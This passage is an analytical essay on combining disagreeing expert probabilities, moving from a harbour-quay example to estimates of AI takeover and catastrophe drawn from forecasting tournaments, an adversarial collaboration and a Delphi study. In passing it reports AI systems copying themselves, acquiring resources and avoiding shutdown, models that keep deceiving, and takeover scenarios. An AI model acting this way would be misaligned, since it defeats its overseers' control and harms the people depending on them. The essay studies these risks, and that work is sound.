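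If permissivism is true, rational impartial observers with the same evidence may hold different beliefs. One might give clay a probability of 0.3 and another 0.7, and two panels could choose differently without either being wrong. SHELF's question about what the observer "might reasonably believe" fits this view better than the word "the" in "the rational impartial observer", which suggests that there is only one.

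A middle position seems more plausible for the quay. The evidence could make a weight of 0.01 for clay irrational but leave open whether 0.4 or 0.6 is better. A panel can report this without solving the philosophical problem by publishing the weight it chose and the range of weights it would have accepted. A believer in uniqueness will think the range shows that the panel failed to find the one right answer, while a permissivist may think every weight in the range is right.

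### Deciding without a single distribution

If the panel can't agree on a weight, the owner still has to do something about the quay. Suppose there are three options, with these total costs in thousands of pounds, including any later damage:

| | If the quay stands on rock | If it stands on clay |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 100 |
| Fit adjustable supports | 15 | 60 |
| Drive deep piles | 40 | 40 |

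The panel could give the owner a separate distribution for each model. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests this approach when experts' differences reflect schools of thought. The owner would then learn that leaving the quay alone is better under the rock model and that piles are better under the clay model. CCSP reports that deep disagreements sometimes make little difference to a policy and are sometimes critical. This disagreement is critical because the better choice depends on which model is right.

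This approach requires the owner to weigh the geologists' arguments despite knowing less geology than they do. But the owner doesn't need an exact weight. On average, leaving the quay alone is cheapest if the probability of clay is below about 27%, piles are cheapest above about 56%, and supports are cheapest in between. Geologists who could never agree on a number might agree that an observer's weight would fall between those limits.

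The panel could also give the observer a set of probabilities, an approach known as imprecise probability. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) allows experts to state bounds on a probability instead of one value. Some people's beliefs seem to take this form. Somebody might pay 50p for a ticket that wins £1 if a fair coin lands heads, but refuse to pay 50p for a similar ticket on clay or for one on rock. Millner and colleagues question the usual assumption that a single probability distribution captures everything a climate scientist believes. French also rejects Lindley's rule that probabilities should describe all uncertainty, though he admits he would dearly like it to be true.

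Bounds can leave the owner without an answer, though. If the probability of clay is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, each of the three options is cheapest somewhere in the range. Treating all the values in the range as equally likely would give the owner a single probability again, their average of 0.5. CCSP advises against most attempts to put probabilities on probabilities, because there is no true probability to be uncertain about. Supporters of imprecise probability can accept this, since their bounds don't assign probabilities to the values in the range.

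The way an analyst constructs the bounds also matters. EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), which assessed bisphenol A in food, combined the experts' judgements both by averaging and by "enveloping", which takes the lowest and highest cumulative probability that any expert gave at each dose. Publishing both is a good idea, because readers can see the range of opinion next to the average. But an envelope can lose something that the experts agree on. One geologist gives a probability of almost 0 that the quay will sink by less than 5 cm, and the other gives almost 1. The envelope between their cumulative curves even contains a normal distribution centred on 5 cm with 95% of its probability between 3 and 7 cm, although both geologists consider sinking of 3 to 7 cm nearly impossible. Listing the two original distributions would avoid this problem.

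Other methods look for a choice that does acceptably well under every model. They are meant for deep uncertainty, in which the parties don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. One rule compares each option with the best option under the same model and selects the one with the smallest worst-case extra cost. Supports cost at most £20,000 more than the best option, while piles can cost £40,000 more and leaving the quay alone can cost £60,000 more. The rule therefore selects supports, which neither geologist would recommend.

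A more cautious owner might look only at the worst total cost and choose piles, because they never cost more than £40,000. So the owner has to choose a rule instead of a probability, and that choice can matter just as much.

Both rules also ignore how plausible each model is. If a borehole reduced the probability of clay to 1%, leaving the quay alone would cost £1,000 on average and supports would cost more than £15,000, yet the rule that favoured supports would still favour them. The owner may have to pay for protection against any model on the list, however implausible. Somebody must therefore decide which models are serious enough to include, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

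An adaptive plan can reduce the harm from being wrong. Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes proposed adaptive strategies for cutting emissions in the same issue of *Climatic Change* as Keith's paper. The harbour owner could fit supports now, measure the quay every year and drive piles only if it starts to sink. This works if the measurements distinguish the models before it is too late to act. Measurements may do that for a quay, but most of the climate experts whom Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed expected 20 more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

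## Probabilities of AI catastrophe as a test case

The two geologists who argued about rock and clay could settle the matter by drilling a borehole. Experts who disagree about AI catastrophe also hold incompatible models, but they have found no comparable test. Published estimates run from about one in a thousand to one in two, though they don't all describe the same event or cover the same years. A rational impartial observer who had listened to all these experts would still have to report a probability. Nobody seems to have published an elicitation that asks a panel what that probability would be, so the evidence has to come from studies that used other methods.

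### Two positions from November 2026

Paul Christiano pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions that matter, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

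Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year figure, which assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance that the system, if built, would take over before the end of the year.

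Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative. But they expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They reject the idea that superintelligence will simply remove these bottlenecks. They want a broad range of defences against AI risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They summarise their position in four theses, none of which gives a probability of takeover.

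The two sides may disagree partly about parameters, such as the year in which AI systems will reach some level of skill. But if both learned that AI would be doing all the work of the leading AI researchers by next summer, the probability of a takeover should rise sharply on Christiano's model. Patel reports Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of controlling it. On the other model, the probability should rise much less, because armies, banks and power companies would still take years to hand over anything important. If the two sides disagreed only about a date, their probabilities would move closer together after the same news.

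In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published earlier that year, sets out their view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and criticises the habit of treating it like a separate species. The observer doesn't need a middle ground because, as with the quay, it is possible to be unsure which model is right without believing in a world halfway between them.

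### The 2022 forecasting tournament

People with these opposing views have argued at length under controlled conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on the relevant risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, worked in teams and had incentives to write persuasive reasons for their forecasts.

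The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so the forecasts are more useful as a record of how people disagree than as a current estimate.

The superforecasters' figure was low partly because the tournament defined "extinction" as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Their median for a disaster in which AI killed a tenth of humanity was 2.13%, more than five times their median for extinction. Some forecasters argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. Someone could accept everything Christiano says about takeover and still give extinction a low probability for this reason.

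How the organisers asked the question also affected the answers. They surveyed members of the public too, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and showed different example probabilities. Experts are presumably less suggestible, but a facilitator would be unwise to assume they are immune.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

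The experts gave all four outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, and multiplying the four ratios makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. That figure probably overstates the evidence that the observer should trust the experts more, because the four surprises probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, and multiplying counts it several times. The outcomes also concern how fast AI improves, which isn't the main dispute if a superforecaster's low number depends on how hard it would be to kill everybody.

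The superforecasters did better on other questions. Both groups underestimated the cost of green hydrogen and overestimated the amount of carbon capture by 2024, and the experts' errors were larger. Assuming that the world changes slowly would have given accurate forecasts for carbon capture but poor ones for AI. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend.

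The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Cooke's approach would weight the experts by their scores on questions like these. Here the scores would give almost no reason to weight people who think AI catastrophe is likely more or less than people who don't.

### Eight weeks of argument

Because a tournament with dozens of questions leaves little time for any one of them, in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism community. Over eight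 weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions:

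| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

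Persuasion accounts for little of even the small movement in the first two rows. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The camps agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, as the third row shows, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main differences: how long AI would take to become far better than humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The 405-year gap between the dates in the fourth row is too large to come from two readings of the same trend. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas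 the concerned participants started from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out when humans arrived.

The camps also differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The geologists had the same dispute over a single survey, but this one covers a whole type of argument.

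Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement, narrowing the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

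The participants were still open to changing their minds. For at least half of each camp, the study found a question about as informative as this invented one: a concerned participant who starts at 25% gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the two camps mostly found different questions informative. For the concerned participants, these were about research on making AI safe, and for the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Both camps also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which is reasonable but gives an outsider nothing to check.

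Misunderstanding explains some disagreements, as it did for the doctors who were thinking of different patients. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against that explanation here, because each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of the study noted that the sceptics' summary of the concerned camp left out that camp's first point, which was that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because this point reverses the burden of proof. Disaster is unlikely if it requires a long chain of events, but likely if avoiding it does.

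Another reader claimed that if an argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad one. The later benchmark results weaken this claim, since the superforecasters had been more surprised by AI progress of the two groups. But the results don't refute it, because the argument at issue is about catastrophe rather than progress.

People fail to converge on topics other than AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. In about 34% of the responses, scholars reported that someone had changed their beliefs. In 24% they reported no change, and in most of the rest they called it complicated. The institute has since set up a longer-running panel of experts, announced in *Introducing LEAP*. Most of the 2023 questions will have answers in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open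 how much a correct forecast for 2030 should count in favour of a forecast for 2100.

### What an average would report

An analyst who needed one number from these groups could have it in seconds. The next table treats each group's median as the opinion of a single expert, gives both equal weight, and applies the linear average and the geometric average of the odds:

| | The two medians | Linear average | Geometric average of odds |
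|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament (extinction) | 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2023 collaboration, start | 0.10% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 2023 collaboration, end | 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The choice of formula makes little difference for the tournament, but for the collaboration one answer is about six times the other. (An ordinary average of the odds, without the square root, gives 11%.) A government that would pay for a safeguard only if the probability exceeded 5% would buy it under one formula but not the other.

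The two averages also differ in how much each group's estimate affects them. If the sceptics doubled their final estimate to 0.24%, the linear average would rise by only 0.06 percentage points, while the geometric average would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. The linear average is in effect half the concerned camp's estimate. It would be almost the same whether the sceptics concluded after their 80 hours that the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

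An observer who weighted the two camps' models could get either answer, depending on the weights. Equal weights give 10.1%, while a weight of 8% on the concerned camp's model and 92% on the sceptics' gives 1.7%. So an analyst who picks the geometric average for its mathematical properties has taken a side in the dispute about AI, probably without noticing.

Neither calculation is quite what the observer needs, because each camp's estimate already allows for the chance that its view is wrong. A concerned participant might reach 20% by giving a 40% weight to a model in which catastrophe has a 50% chance, and assuming no risk if the model is false. A sceptic might give the same model a weight of only 0.24% and reach 0.12%. An observer who combined the 20% and the 0.12% would be discounting twice for the chance that the model is false. It would be better to ask both camps first how likely catastrophe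 would be if the model were true, and then how likely the model is to be true.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures from a much larger panel. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

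"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale harm to something like privacy or democracy. Assuming nobody adopts additional measures against AI risks, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming governments and companies make cost-effective efforts, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimate for misaligned AI, the risk closest to Christiano's takeover, fell from about 17% to 9%.

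The definition probably explains much of the difference from earlier studies. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They also acknowledge that experts rating the same risk may have imagined different routes to catastrophe. One may have pictured a stock market crash and another a plague.

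Each published figure is the mean of the individual experts' probabilities. Saeri and colleagues accurately describe these means as a summary of expert belief, which is different from an impartial observer's distribution. Nobody asked the panel what an impartial person should conclude from the reasons it had exchanged, and a mean does not reflect how good those reasons were or how much they overlapped. Experts also rated only the risks within their expertise, so different groups of people produced the 24 figures.

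An observer would also have to judge how the risks are related. If the 24 outcomes were independent, the panel's figures would imply a probability of about 89% or more that at least one catastrophe happens by 2030. If the outcomes all tended to happen together, the probability could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this probability and warn readers not to infer it, since the outcomes are probably correlated. It may be the most important number for a government that wants to know how worried to be overall.

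MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. That may be right, but the paper calls 10% a descriptive reference level and says that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below it. Such frameworks were presumably not written for an average of estimates from people who had different catastrophes in mind.

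### Breaking the disagreement into steps

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy proposed a method closer to what an observer needs. They represent experts' views as different probabilities on the branches of a fault tree, rather than combining the experts' final probabilities. Engineers draw these diagrams to show which combinations of events would make a system fail. Their example is a published dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

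A simplified tree with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose catastrophe requires that somebody builds a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with human survival, and that people fail to contain it:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Its goals conflict with survival, if built | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Containment fails, if its goals conflict | 0.8 | 0.1 |
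| Catastrophe | 36% | 0.45% |

The experts agree completely about the first step, although their totals differ by a factor of 80. If Expert 2 accepted Expert 1's figure for goals, Expert 2's total would rise tenfold, to 4.5%. Research on how AI systems acquire goals would therefore be more useful to these two than another forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The tournament's participants could have used this information, and so could a SHELF panel.

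The experts' answers still have to be combined after the tree breaks the question into steps. Averaging their probabilities at each step and then multiplying gives 11%, while averaging their totals gives 18%. The first method gives a lower figure because it mixes Expert 1's view of goals with Expert 2's view of containment, just as independent draws mixed rock and clay. If each expert's answers come from a single view of what AI is like, the observer should keep that expert's answers together.

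A more serious limitation is that someone has to choose the tree's structure. Kapoor and colleagues might not accept any tree whose first branch is the creation of a superintelligence, because it leaves out the slow adoption of AI by institutions. The concerned camp in the 2023 study might prefer a tree of everything that has to go right. Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small number, so a tree of conditions for disaster tends to give a low probability of disaster, and a tree of conditions for safety tends to give a high one.

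### Whether policy should use such numbers

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They see no trustworthy way to estimate them. Insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's personal probability is not such a reason.

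The rational impartial observer was meant to answer this kind of objection, since SHELF offers a belief that belongs to no interested party and comes with a record of the arguments. But the record helps only if an outsider can see how the arguments led to the probability. With AI catastrophe, the last step is choosing how much weight to give one of two models, and the probability depends mostly on that choice.

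The standard reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anybody states it. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe. A government minimising expected cost should buy it if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, so if it declines, it is acting as if the probability were lower. Refusing to discuss the number leaves that judgement in place and makes it harder to criticise.

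This reply is correct, but it shows less than its supporters tend to assume. Declining the safeguard shows at most that the government's probability is below 1%, and not even that if the government doubts that the safeguard works or objects to how it would treat people. A rough bound is often enough. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance that most of humanity dies as for a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A government could act on that view without settling which probability is right, although the median sceptic's 0.12% is below this range.

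In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you know of only one side in six with a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides might have stars too, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

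An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), a confident judgement that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), almost complete ignorance. Lohn shows that the camps in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it.

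This improves discussion. "I have little evidence either way" and "I have good evidence that the chance is one in four" should lead to different research, even if they lead to the same bet today. A facilitator could put both questions to a SHELF panel in a few minutes.

It doesn't help much with combining the answers, as Lohn partly concedes. Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes, multiplies the experts' numbers and discards the contradictions. Applied to the final medians of 0.12% and 20%, it gives a Belief of 0.03% if the rest of each camp's probability is assigned to no catastrophe. If the rest is treated as ignorance, it gives a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 100%. The 0.03% is lower than either camp's estimate because the rule treats the two estimates as independent and counts a probability of 20% as evidence against catastrophe, which the concerned camp can't have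 meant. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which again gives 1.7% if neither camp admits to any ignorance.

Belief and Plausibility alone are also not enough to act on. If they are 0.05% and 99%, the government still needs either a probability or a rule about how cautious to be before it can decide whether to buy the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single number for AI catastrophe can justify a controversial policy by itself. But their preferred alternatives, such as building resilience, also cost money, and somebody has to judge how much is worth spending.

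### A SHELF session on one AI event

If a government asked for a SHELF workshop anyway, the organiser would first need an event that everyone could recognise. One candidate is that AI systems which no person or organisation controls prevent the US government from commanding its armed forces for a period of 30 consecutive days ending before 1 January 2030. This is close to what Christiano means by takeover, and it avoids arguments about what counts as a catastrophe.

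This definition also excludes the case where AI systems get their way by persuading officials, because the generals would still be giving orders. A looser definition would cover this case but let the experts answer different questions, as they probably did in the Delphi study. The tighter definition seems better, as long as its exclusions are stated in the final report.

Choosing the panel is harder. O'Hagan would probably have Christiano and Kapoor send written submissions rather than sit on the panel. The panel might then consist of an AI safety researcher, a superforecaster, a specialist in military computer security, a historian of technology, and someone who studies coups. They could probably listen to each other. But many who know the arguments best have spent years defending one side, and a panel that excludes them may not notice when it has misunderstood something.

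The dossier would contain studies such as two that Lohn cites. In one, AI models that had begun to deceive continued to do so 85% of the time. In the other, models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The experts could agree on what these studies found, but would be less likely to agree on what the findings imply about a real army in 2029.

The private round would work to some extent. Since the event either happens or doesn't, each expert would give one probability instead of a range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator should ask for it both as a percentage and as odds, because the public's estimates changed with the format, and should ask the expert about any large difference between the two.

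The discussion would probably be the most useful part of the day. The experts might find that one had assumed AI companies would take no precautions and another that governments would step in after the first serious incident. Both could then state their probabilities for each case, which could remove a good deal of apparent disagreement. Christiano's figures of 10% and 50% show how easily a headline can omit the condition a speaker attached to a probability.

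SHELF guards against bargaining by asking about the observer in a different form from the private round. This would fail for a single yes-or-no event, because there is only one probability to ask for and everybody has already written theirs down. The facilitator could instead ask about the steps to a takeover: whether a system capable of it will exist by the given date, whether the system would attempt it, and whether the attempt would succeed. The panel should answer separately for each model to avoid mixing them.

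Suppose the panel manages this and agrees that the observer would give the event a 40% chance if AI can improve itself rapidly and overwhelm human institutions, and a 0.1% chance if those institutions set the pace. Agreement this far is plausible, since an expert can say what follows from a model without believing it. The facilitator then asks what probability the observer would give the first model. The event's overall probability is about 4% if the answer is 10%, and about 20% if the answer is 50%.

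The session would most likely break down here. An expert who wants 0.5 will point to the arguments that capable systems tend to seek power, and one who wants 0.1 will point to how long factories took to adopt electricity. To choose between them, the observer needs a view on how much to trust a long theoretical argument relative to a historical pattern. The camps in the 2023 study could not agree on this in eight weeks. Being rational and impartial doesn't settle the question, just as it didn't in the case of rock and clay.

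The panel might still agree on a weight, since O'Hagan's panels have always reached agreement. But if they agreed on 0.3, it would be hard to tell whether they had judged that to be the observer's weight or had just split the difference between 0.1 and 0.5, and nothing in the discussion would help the facilitator check. If each expert had privately written down the observer's weight first, the facilitator could at least see whether they had the same observer in mind.

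A version of this test would be easy to run at the end of a collaboration like the one in 2023, when participants have already studied the arguments. The organisers could ask each participant what an impartial person would believe after reading everything the two camps had written. If the sceptics said 4% and the concerned participants said 6%, imagining the observer would have brought their answers close together, which eight weeks of argument did not do. If they said 0.3% and 18%, each camp would have imagined an observer who agreed with it. The tournament used a slightly similar question when it rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, but it asked them what others believed rather than what others should believe.

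Waiting until 2030 wouldn't settle much. If the event hasn't happened by then, an observer who said 4% will have given that outcome only 1.2 times the probability that one who said 20% did. If it has happened, scoring the panel will matter little. So if the facilitator reaches the question of the weight and the experts' private answers are far apart, the facilitator should stop there and give the government the 40%, the 0.1% and the range of weights the experts were prepared to defend.
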